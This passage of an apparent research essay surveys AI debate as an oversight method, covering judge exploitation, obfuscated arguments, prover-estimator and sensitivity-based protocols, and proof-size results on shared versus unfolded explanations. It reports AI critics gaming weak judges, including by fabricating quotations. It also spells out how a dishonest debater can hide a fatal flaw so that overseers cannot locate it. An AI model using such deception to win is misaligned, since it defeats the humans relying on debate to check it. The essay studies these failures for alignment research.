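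In debate, critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, they wrote at great length and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but these also left critics less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, critics often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply improved the results with this weaker judge, although it had made no difference with the normal one.

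Kenton and colleagues also tried something closer to a decomposition by telling the model to write its solution in short numbered steps, so that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The test had no critic to pick out a weak step, and the reward depended on the judge's verdict on the final answer. The result shows that listing small steps does not by itself prevent reward hacking, but it provides little evidence about a tree with a critic.

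In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people as well as models. They collected decisions from 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the risks of mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three rounds of up to 100 words each. In the basic version, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. With a single adviser who argued for one side, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

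The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of them, but accuracy was 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised it to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate added nothing. Most of the AI judges showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

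### Rounds of critique and levels of a tree

Each level of a debate tree replaces a claim with easier ones. A rebuttal may do this, but it may also repeat the original argument or raise a new point, so more rounds do not necessarily make a deeper tree.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of levels of criticism. In the study, 32 graduates answered exam questions, critiqued pairs of other people's answers, then critiqued pairs of those critiques, and so on. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for the original answers to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8% at successive levels. Much of this gain came from combining more people's work, since a majority vote among original answers reached 85.9% with about as much effort as the last stage. When AI models wrote the answers and critiques, people did worse at the third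 level of critique than at the second in three of four tests. Each critic also saw the earlier material, so there was more to read at every level, whereas a judge in Ought's experiment saw only one step.

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, compared debates with no critique, one critique, and a critique followed by a rebuttal. It generated many solutions to each problem and selected those that scored best with a weak judge. On programming problems, selecting without a critique made the chosen solutions less accurate, and adding a critique reversed this effect. A rebuttal further improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles, but reduced it on proofs in Lean. With 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, one question required more than 52,000 model calls. Each extra round multiplies the number of calls, so deeper debates are hard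 to study with this method. The group suggested future work on protocols that encourage recursively splitting claims into simpler sub-claims.

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that builds trees of claims to find limitations that a scientific paper does not mention. One model proposes a limitation and supports it with a quotation. After a rebuttal, it has to revise or withdraw the claim. A moderator may then add a more specific claim underneath. The developers stop after one added level because going deeper found few additional limitations and made the results much less precise. This is evidence that depth can make results worse, but these trees grow by adding new criticisms, not by reducing a root claim to easier ones that justify it.

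In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested a recursive protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. One model, the prover, breaks a claim about a long text into sub-claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then breaks up the sub-claim where it thinks the estimate is most wrong. This repeats until the claims are simple enough, and stronger models then judge the last one by majority vote.

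Neither the prover nor the estimator learned to play well. The smallest estimator showed no clear improvement after training and was right only about 60% of the time, while the prover's behaviour barely changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also failed to improve reliably. In a sample debate, the first sub-claim misrepresented the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. A judge who verified that last sub-claim would have learned almost nothing about the original question.

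Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what the models can learn from the rewards. But their models were very small by 2026 standards, they kept the trees shallow to save computing power, and they did not reward the prover directly for relevant sub-claims. Stronger models might do better. In this experiment, the trees failed before anyone could test whether the protocol handles obfuscated arguments.

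## How a decomposition can hide a flaw

Guan and Hou were testing a remedy for a problem that first appeared in debates between people. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was false. They called these "obfuscated arguments" and had no fix for them.

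### Debates about icebergs

The debaters knew a lot of physics and argued about questions such as what happens to the water level when icebergs with different things inside them melt. The judges were online workers who knew much less. To preserve this gap, Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

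Earlier debates had exposed other tricks, and the project had changed its rules to stop them. For example, when two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't know the subject cannot tell which accusation to pursue. The new rules let a debater choose the next claim to examine by giving up a small part of their score. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, reach the mistake, and gain more points than they gave up, while a dishonest debater with no real mistake to find keeps losing points without gaining any back.

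Debate exposes a mistake only if the honest debater knows where it is, and dishonest debaters found a way to prevent that. They pick a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and if it is false, assuming it should help support the wrong answer. They then argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies their answer. After many repetitions, they either are defending something true or have collected many false claims to build on.

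As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every statement. Honest arguments could also be long and delicate. One had around 30 statements with less than half of the tree written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

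The evidence consists of examples, with no measured success rate. Barnes told Filan that the project had not robustly shown that people can construct arguments that hide a flaw. The researchers had made a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone could become good at making them with practice.

### One false step among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a single flaw can be equally likely to be anywhere. Suppose F is false. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true, then makes two claims:

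- (1) A
- (2) If A, then F.

Claims (1) and (2) together imply F, which is false, so they cannot both be true. If A is true, (2) is false. If A is false, (1) is false and (2) is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. An opponent who is certain that F is false still has to guess which claim to challenge.

The debater then defends (1) with another unsettled statement, B, by claiming "A or B" and "if B, then A". They defend (2) in the same way with a statement C. There are now four claims, and exactly one is false:

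| A | B or C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is false | A or B |
| False | B is true | If B, then A |
| True | C is false | (2) or C |
| True | C is true | If C, then (2) |

Each further level doubles the number of claims, but only one at each level is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of picking a true one. An honest argument of the same size would always pass this check, so the judge learns almost nothing from one debate about whether the argument is honest.

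A more concrete example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that this is wrong, but cannot reliably say which half is wrong without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof that the test works, claiming that some step is wrong but they cannot tell which.

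Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding an error in the proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so failing to find one is good evidence that the proof is sound. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Barnes told Filan that a long argument about forces might look fishy, because arguments about energy are generally simpler, but that there would be no such clue in quantum physics. Even a debater who has this kind of suspicion may be unable to justify it to a judge, because it comes from having solved many problems.

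### The assumption that fails

Obfuscated arguments are consistent with Harth's reasoning, because every explanation of a false claim still contains a false statement. The second debater in Ideal Debate, who can search everything, would find it. The theorem about PSPACE also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, and finding a false statement can take far more work than writing the argument that contains it.

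In the tree with a million leaves, if each list of ten contains one false statement and the second debater can only guess which one, that debater will reach a false leaf in one debate out of a million. The judge would do equally well by checking a random leaf.

Barnes and Christiano expected debaters to have limited power. They had hoped that AI systems would represent a problem in clever ways and could explain to the judge only the parts in dispute. But an expert's concepts may not translate into any argument that a layperson can follow. The expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer and still be unable to find the mistake in a long argument written in simpler terms. Amplification has the same weakness, because a decomposition may include questions that the model cannot answer.

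They concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument therefore has to be small enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion could be false only if it had many flaws.

### Writing the whole argument out

A reader of "Debate update" suggested that the debaters first write out their arguments in full, in language the judge understands, and then quote from each other's text. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves that a similar method works. Alice writes down every step, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial computation and the judge needs far less. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

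Alice can no longer hide the flaw, because Bob can check each step and has time to check them all. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out possible factors, she would have to write out a division for every number up to its square root, which is about 10³⁰⁸. She cannot write out that many. The honest side's proof that the number is not prime is short enough to write down.

The drawback is that the full justification can be very long. If Alice drafts a legal contract, the judge may need to read only a few sentences of it, but Alice has to justify every passage in advance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares this to asking a programmer for documentation so complete that it answers every plausible criticism. An AI system could probably write out a tree with six levels and a million leaves, but a tree with twelve levels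 and the same branching would have a trillion.

The method also has a version for uncertain judgments. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because she thinks there is a 75% chance a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

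The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how much the final probability can change when the probabilities of individual judgments change slightly. For an argument with T steps, the method therefore saves effort only if K is well below √T. If 1,000 steps all have to hold and each becomes 0.01% less certain, the conclusion becomes about 9.5% less certain, so K is nearly 1,000, while √T is only about 32. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though the constants in such proofs are usually much larger than a practical version would need.

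### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate, first released in 2025, to avoid writing everything out. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then has to find a probability that is wrong, and Bob no longer has to find the false sub-claim. If neither of them knows where the flaw is, Bob wins.

Here is one round in which Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime:

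1. Bob has run a primality test, so he gives her claim a probability of 0%.
2. Alice offers two sub-claims. The number has no divisor from 2 up to X, and none between X and its square root.
3. Bob replies that exactly one of these is false and that he has no idea which, so each gets 50%.
4. The protocol draws one outcome at random from Bob's reply and works out what it implies for the main claim. Alice gains if she has correctly said that Bob's earlier 0% was too low. But every outcome in Bob's reply makes the main claim false, so she gains nothing.
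5. Alice picks one of the two sub-claims for the next round, where she will say whether 50% is too high or too low.

Alice doesn't know either, so on average she gains nothing from step 5. In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's probability with human judgment. By then the question may be whether one particular number divides RSA-2048, and Bob may say that this is extremely unlikely. If Alice bets that it is even less likely, she will nearly always win a tiny amount but very occasionally lose a large one, and on average these cancel out.

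Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers, because separate probabilities for each sub-claim can contradict his earlier estimate. If he treated the two sub-claims as independent coin tosses, both would be true 25% of the time. Alice could profit from the difference between that and his earlier estimate of 0%.

An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires a condition called stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, whenever each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being answered wrongly, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated.

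Suppose Alice is honest and needs 100 true sub-claims to support her conclusion. Bob, who is dishonest, replies that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives the conclusion a probability of 0% but each sub-claim a probability of 99%, so Alice can find an error of only one percentage point in any one sub-claim. For this argument, ρ is 100.

The stakes increase by a factor of ρ in each round, so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late wins back whatever she lost earlier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with d levels:

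- Completeness means that true claims can win. If Alice can answer all her own sub-claims correctly and her decomposition is ρ-stable, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- Soundness means that false claims do badly. For every strategy Alice might use, some Bob with comparable computing power can limit her average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is an error that Bob can reduce with more computation.

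Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a delicate argument can't help her if she is dishonest. The protocol also rejects delicate arguments from an honest Alice, because it can't distinguish them from dishonest ones.

The main theorem in the first version was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one sub-claim is given the answers to others. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own. In the example with 100 sub-claims, Bob's reply makes the last one certainly false if the first 99 are true, which is a huge error in the conditional probability. But Alice looks at one sub-claim at a time and finds an error of only one point.

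Even the corrected protocol gives a weak training signal. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256 on average. If she answers 90% of questions correctly, Bob can reduce this by about 0.0004, a difference that would take a great many debates to detect during training. The bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims, which is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

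The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure that constructs him, because each step needs the true answers. Training would have to find him another way. His best strategy also depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The small models that Guan and Hou trained did not get close to playing like this.

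### Drawing sub-claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob first checks whether a few mistakes in her answers could change the conclusion. If they could, her argument is too sensitive and she loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random and the debate continues on that sub-claim. After d levels, the judge checks the last sub-claim.

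Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half really do, so she must be lying about at least one sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of the ones she says support the claim. If Bob picks one of those at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie, even if he knows nothing about the papers.

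If Alice says that only 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to give her a false majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching it. The table shows what happens with other majorities among 99 papers:

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one draw finds a lie | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
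| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

With 66 papers, 16 random draws give Bob a better than 99% chance of catching a lie.

The last column is the fractional block sensitivity, which extends this reasoning to any rule for combining sub-claims. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice's answers to all of them were wrong. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of at least 0, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total:

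ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q)

In the example with 66 papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other papers a weight of 0. This makes ρ 66/17, or about 3.9.

Bob then draws each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights sum to at least 1, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing one of them. This ρ is also the smallest number for which the decomposition is ρ-stable, so an honest Alice must meet the same requirement in both protocols.

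If ρ is the same at every level, Bob's chance of following a lie all the way to the judge is at least 1/ρ^d. Suppose a tree has three levels and every claim rests on 66 out of 99 sub-claims. Bob's chance is then about 1 in 59, and if the debate is repeated about 270 times, he has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. An exhaustive search would have to cover all q^d leaves, or 99³ = 970,299.

Bob only needs to understand how the answers combine, not work out which one is false. This is much easier than what the second debater does in Ideal Debate. The guarantees are also stronger than those of prover-estimator debate, because they hold for every question instead of on average, and each side's honest strategy works no matter what the other does.

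*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every step in a tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and all the leaves are different, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε under all possible judgments needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgments. For the three-level tree and an error rate of 10%, that is 47. The bound holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the whole tree. The total includes Bob's own predictions of the judge's answers.

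The bound depends on treating human judgment as a black box. Bob can ask what the judge thinks of a statement, but he can't see how the judge decides or use one answer to work out another. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that this assumption matters, because if the answers follow a polynomial of low enough degree, one system can prove its result without an opponent to a checker who asks for a single answer. They suggest that this could be a first step towards methods for sources of answers that a simple machine-learning model can learn to predict. Human judgment surely isn't a simple polynomial, but it does have some patterns.

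### When every sub-claim has to hold

The debate trees in earlier sections have the worst possible sensitivity. Harth's explanations work only if every member is true, so each member is a sensitive block on its own. Each therefore needs a weight of at least 1, and with q members the total is q.

So ρ = q and ρ^d = q^d. For a tree with ten statements in each list and six levels, ρ^d is a million, the same as the number of leaves. If Bob has no idea where the flaw is, breaking up the claim saves nothing over checking every leaf. The lower bound implies that changing the rules of the debate won't help either, as long as the tree and the black box stay the same.

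Bob can improve on this without perfect knowledge, however. If he can narrow each list of ten down to two suspects and guess between them, he will be right six times in a row with probability 1/64. The damage an obfuscated argument does therefore depends on how much Bob can rule out, and also on the number of levels. With 20 levels instead of six, and still narrowing each list to two, he would succeed about once in a million debates.

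A majority vote doesn't completely remove the problem. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, everyone agrees beforehand on how the sub-claims combine. In Harth's trees, an implication statement specifies how they combine, and that statement may be false. Bob has to give it a weight of 1, because the conclusion fails without it. In the example with 66 papers, this raises ρ from 3.9 to 4.9. Every other statement that is necessary for the conclusion also adds 1.

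### What spare evidence buys

An argument has spare evidence if it would still hold without some of its sub-claims. People usually value this as protection against honest mistakes. In a debate it also makes lies easier to catch, because a liar has to put false statements in many places instead of one.

Suppose an argument has 25 steps and every step has to hold. If the conclusion is false, there may be only one bad step, and Bob finds it 4% of the time if he checks one step at random. Now suppose the 25 steps are split into five separate lines of evidence with five steps each, and the conclusion follows if any three lines are sound. Alice claims that all five are sound. If the conclusion is false, at least three lines contain a bad step, so at least 3 of the 25 steps are bad and a random check finds one at least 12% of the time.

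More evidence doesn't help if one line of it would have been enough by itself. Alice could have given only that line, and Bob would have found its bad step 20% of the time. Adding four more complete proofs leaves his chance at 20%. The benefit comes from replacing one long argument with several shorter ones, none of which has to be conclusive. Arguments like this might have helped the honest side in the physics debates, but nobody has run that experiment.

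With enough spare evidence, the checker may not need an opponent. Chen and colleagues study computations whose result stays the same if a small share ε of the human answers is wrong. In one of their protocols, a single system commits to all the answers, and the checker then examines 2/ε of them at random. If ε is 5%, the checker examines 40 answers. If more than 5% of all the answers are wrong, the checker has at most a 14% chance of missing every wrong one, and repeating the protocol lowers that chance. But the protocols require a complete description of the computation, so they don't yet cover tasks that people don't know how to do.

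Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a judge's occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help an argument survive a wrong majority answer when its conclusion depends on every question. If there are 100 such questions and five people answer each one, changing three of the 500 answers is enough to reverse the conclusion, provided all three are to the same question.

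All these methods exclude some true claims. If a candidate wins an election by one vote, an honest Alice cannot show this with an argument that would survive a few wrong sub-claims. Long mathematical proofs are a more important case, because one bad step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean for mathematical sub-claims and using debate for questions with less precise evidence. Lean can verify a proof in which every step matters because it checks every step.

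For fully formal problems, the PCP theorem shows how to rewrite a solution with enough redundant evidence that a checker can test it by reading just three randomly chosen bits. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the theorem is false for computations that have to consult a black box, such as human judgment.

The hardest cases are therefore long arguments in ordinary language in which every step matters. Legal contracts are a good example. One disastrous clause ruins a contract even if the other 500 are good, and companies have lost millions because of a misplaced comma. Lean cannot be used to check what a clause means to a court. Alice can still write out her whole argument and let Bob search it, but this is practical only if the argument is short enough to write out and people agree closely about each step.

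## Why repetition is free for a judge and costly for a reader

A debate tree can contain explanations of the same sub-claim in several places. Harth notes that this repetition does no harm in a debate, which follows only one path through the tree, but that someone explaining a subject to a single reader would want to avoid it. Repetition is different from spare evidence, which lets a claim survive when some of its sub-claims are false, because explaining a sub-claim eight times in the same way gives it no more support than explaining it once.

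### The tenth Fibonacci number

The Fibonacci numbers begin with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. Suppose the first debater claims that F(10) = 55 and justifies it with two sub-claims, F(9) = 34 and F(8) = 21. If the second debater challenges F(9), the first justifies it with F(8) = 21 again and F(7) = 13. The tree continues down to F(0) and F(1), which are leaves because the definition gives their values.

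If we leave out the implication statements and draw a separate node for each appearance of a claim, the full tree has 177 nodes but only 11 different claims. F(8) appears twice, F(7) three times, F(6) five times and F(1) 55 times. No path is longer than nine steps, because each step lowers the index by at least one and F(1) is a leaf.

In general, the tree for F(n) has 2F(n + 1) − 1 nodes:

| Root claim | Nodes in the full tree | Different claims | Longest path |
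|---|---|---|---|
| F(10) | 177 | 11 | 9 steps |
| F(20) | 21,891 | 21 | 19 steps |
| F(30) | 2,692,537 | 31 | 29 steps |
| F(50) | about 41 billion | 51 | 49 steps |

A judge in a debate about F(50) sees at most 49 short lists and has to verify one statement. Reading the whole tree at one claim per second would take about 1,300 years.

The first debater doesn't have to write the tree out either. For F(10), nine explanations are enough, one for each number from F(2) to F(10), and the debater can reuse each one whenever its claim comes up. Pudlák and Thapen (2026), in *Quantified propositional calculi and narrow implicit proofs*, study a formal version of this idea. A small circuit describes a proof that may be exponentially long by producing any line on request, and a separate written proof shows that the lines fit together correctly.

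Repetition doesn't make a flaw harder to find, as long as every copy of a claim has the same explanation. The tree for F(10) contains 177 claims, but only 11 are different, so the second debater has 11 to examine. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a lower bound on the number of human judgments a checker needs, but the bound applies only if all the leaves are different. It doesn't apply to this tree, because its 89 leaves are copies of two claims.

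### Merging the repeated claims

We can avoid the repetition by drawing each claim once and letting several arrows lead to it. F(8) then has one arrow from F(10) and another from F(9). The result is a graph but no longer a tree, because several routes lead from the root to the same claim. A claim used more than once works like a lemma in mathematics. Listing the claims from the bottom up gives 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, which is how most people would explain the answer.

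Turning the graph back into a tree is called unfolding. Pudlák and Thapen note that unfolding a proof can make it exponentially larger. A graph with V nodes unfolds into a tree with at most 2^(V−1) nodes, so the growth cannot be worse than exponential. For 11 claims the limit is 1,024 nodes, and a graph reaches it if the explanation of each claim uses all the earlier ones.

A large unfolded tree doesn't prove that the claim needs a large tree, because there may be a better explanation. For example, the Fibonacci numbers satisfy

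F(2n) = F(n) × (2F(n + 1) − F(n))

With n = 5, the formula gives 5 × (2 × 8 − 5) = 55. If the first debater uses this formula as a sub-claim and explains F(5) and F(6) in the usual way, the tree has 42 nodes, plus any needed to justify the formula. The judge may find the formula harder to verify than any of the additions.

### Claims for which every tree is enormous

Logicians have studied whether a well-chosen explanation can always keep the tree small. Some of the most precise results concern resolution, a simple proof system that many automated provers use. A resolution proof shows that a set of conditions cannot all be true. Each condition, called a clause, lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The resolution rule derives "y or z" from "x or y" and "not x or z". The proof is complete when it reaches a clause with no alternatives, because nothing can satisfy it.

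In a general resolution proof, a derived clause can serve in any number of later steps. In a tree-like proof it can serve in only one, so a prover that needs it again has to derive it again. Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson (2004), in *Near optimal separation of tree-like and general resolution*, measured the difference with two theorems:

- There is an infinite family of contradictory sets of clauses, of size n, that have general proofs with O(n) lines, while every tree-like proof has at least exp(Ω(n/log n)) lines.
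- If a set of clauses has a general proof with S lines, it also has a tree-like proof with at most exp(O(S log log S / log S)) lines.

The first theorem covers every tree-like proof, so choosing the steps better cannot avoid the growth. The second theorem shows that the gap is nearly as large as possible.

The hard examples describe graphs in which every claim above the bottom depends on two others. The clauses state that the bottom claims hold, that a claim holds whenever the two it depends on hold, and that the top claim does not hold. A general proof works up from the bottom and derives each claim once. The clauses use two variables for each claim, because with only one there would be a short tree-like proof that starts at the top.

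Ben-Sasson and colleagues use a game to show that the trees must be large. In each round, a Prover names a variable, and a Delayer either gives its value or scores a point by letting the Prover choose. The game ends when the values make some clause false. The Prover can play by following one path through a tree-like proof, from the root towards a clause at the bottom. Whenever the Delayer lets the Prover choose, the Prover takes the smaller of two branches, which has at most half of the remaining lines. If the tree has S lines, the Delayer can therefore score at most log₂ S points. So if the Delayer has a strategy that always scores r points, every tree-like proof has at least 2^r lines.

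The Delayer can always score at least the graph's pebbling number minus three. The pebbling number is the smallest number of results that someone must hold in memory at once to work from the bottom of the graph to the top. For the Fibonacci graph it is three, since one can hold the last two numbers, work out the next and forget the oldest. The guaranteed score is then zero, so the argument isn't useful for that graph. But some graphs with n claims have a pebbling number that grows in proportion to n/log n, which forces their trees to be enormous.

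Even these trees have short paths, because a recursive search that sets one variable at a time corresponds to a tree-like proof and never goes deeper than the number of variables. A judge who followed one path would have no reason to notice how large the tree is.

This is still the standard result on proof length. Jaser and Torán (2026) cite it in *The blue pebbling cost and the space in tree-like and negative Resolution* when they compare general and tree-like resolution. They also report a much smaller difference in memory, measured by the number of clauses a proof has to keep available at the same time. The largest known gap there is only a logarithmic factor.

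The theorem holds for resolution but not for every way of arguing. In Frege systems, the ordinary textbook systems for propositional logic, one can rewrite any proof in tree-like form with only a polynomial increase in size. A line in a Frege proof can be a long formula that combines many earlier results and carries them together to the next step. Explanations in ordinary language can also combine results this way, but the judge then has more to take in at each step.

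### Lemmas that cover many cases

F(8) = 21 is the same claim every time it appears. The formula for F(2n) is a more powerful kind of lemma, because one proof of it covers every n. Logicians call the use of a lemma in a proof a cut, and in the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to rewrite any proof in first-order logic without cuts. Carbone (1999) describes the rewritten proof as much simpler in structure but far larger, with many copies of the same subproof, which may themselves contain copies of smaller ones.

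The growth can be much faster than exponential. *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) gives a formula that can be proved in at most 253 lines with cuts, but a resolution refutation of its negation needs at least 10^19,200 clauses.

A simple example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose we know only that 0 is reachable, and that if x is reachable then so is x + 1. Without lemmas, a proof that 65,536 is reachable has to use the second fact 65,536 times. Lemmas let us first prove that larger jumps are possible, then use those to prove much larger ones. If one layer of lemmas lets us reach n, the next lets us reach 2ⁿ, so successive layers reach 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits.

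Buss (2012), in *Sharpened lower bounds for cut elimination*, uses this kind of argument to show how tall such a tower of exponentials can be. Let d be the greatest nesting depth of the formulas used as lemmas. For some proofs, every version without cuts is at least as large as a tower of 2s of height d minus a small constant. Earlier lower bounds gave towers whose height was only a fraction of d, and the new bound nearly matches the known upper bound.

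A debate tree doesn't have to grow this much, because its sub-claims can be general lemmas. Unfolding copies a lemma's explanation but leaves the lemma in place. The results about cuts show what we would lose by giving up lemmas altogether.

### Sharing in real libraries

The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 in Metamath, a system for computer-checked mathematics, is a real counterpart to the Fibonacci example. Metamath treats 2 and 4 as complex numbers, so the proof depends on the whole construction of the complex numbers. Anarcocap-socdem (2024), a member of Metamath's discussion group, posted the software's counts. The theorem depends on 619 others, with 12,178 steps in total, and would have 5,887,862,241,803 steps if fully unfolded. The longest path back to an axiom has 84 layers according to the software, though the project's website gave 184.

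At one step per second, a person could read the shared version in under three and a half hours, but the unfolded version would take about 187,000 years. A judge who followed a single path would pass through at most a couple of hundred layers.

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, found the same pattern in mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. They compared the written length of each definition or theorem with its length after replacing every reference with what it stands for. The written length stays about the same however many layers lie underneath, while the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer, reaching about 10^104 symbols for the longest item. Each item is short enough to read only because readers can rely on names for everything below it.

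### What the reader pays for sharing

A reader of a shared explanation has to remember earlier results or look them up. The pebbling number is one measure of this memory load. For Fibonacci numbers it stays at three however far along the sequence we go, while for the hard graphs it grows almost as fast as the graph. People can write results down, so they seldom have to rederive one they've forgotten. But they still have to find it, recall what its symbols mean and check that it applies.

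Sharing also means a branch can no longer be read on its own. In the proof about primes with separate cases for N prime and N not prime, both cases use the fact that no prime on the list divides N. Proving it once, before the two cases, saves several lines, but someone who reads only the second case has to go back for it. If the two cases needed slightly different versions of the fact, the writer would need a more general lemma to cover both, and it might be harder to understand than either version.

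A mistake in a shared lemma also spreads to everything that uses it. Suppose someone writes F(5) = 6 instead of 5. In the graph, every later number is then wrong, and F(10) comes out as 63. In the tree, F(5) appears eight times, and a mistake in one copy changes the answer only to 56. But the mistake is easier to find and fix in the graph, because there is only one line to check. In the tree, a reader could check seven of the eight copies without finding it.

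### When the copies disagree

Repetition also creates a risk that two copies may not agree. For example, some people start the Fibonacci numbers with F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, which makes F(8) = 34. Suppose a first debater explains F(9) = 34 with the usual numbering and F(8) = 34 with the other one, then adds them to get F(10) = 68. Each branch is correct by its own definition. A judge who follows the second branch down to F(0) = 1 will accept it if that is the branch's definition. A judge who sees only the addition may also accept the sum, since 34 + 34 is 68.

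The answer is wrong under either numbering. This is the problem of ambiguous words again, but repetition makes it easier to miss, because the two meanings are in branches that the judge never sees together. Cross-examination would help too. In the shared graph the mistake is hard to make, because F(9) and F(10) have to use the same value of F(8).

Harth's rule that each statement has only one explanation does not prevent such conflicts, because F(8) = 21 and F(8) = 34 are different statements. If two statements in a tree contradict each other, at least one of them is false, and the second debater in Ideal Debate will know which. A weaker debater may notice the contradiction without knowing which branch to challenge.

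### Links, stored answers and pointers

Writers often compromise by repeating a result but not its explanation. In the Fibonacci graph, nine explanations each use two earlier numbers, so this takes only 18 short mentions. The reader can see that F(8) is 21 without turning back, and needs the earlier explanation only if they doubt it.

Online, a link can take the reader to that explanation. Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem 2p2e4* (1999) gives a short proof of 2 + 2 = 4 whose steps refer to earlier results by name, with a warning that the proof depends on many other steps. A commenter on Harth's post gave the more familiar example of Wikipedia, where a reader confused by a term can open the article about it. Links let readers choose their own path, somewhat as the second debater does. A reader who opens only a few links can ignore the size of the whole structure, but one who needs most of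 them keeps losing their place.

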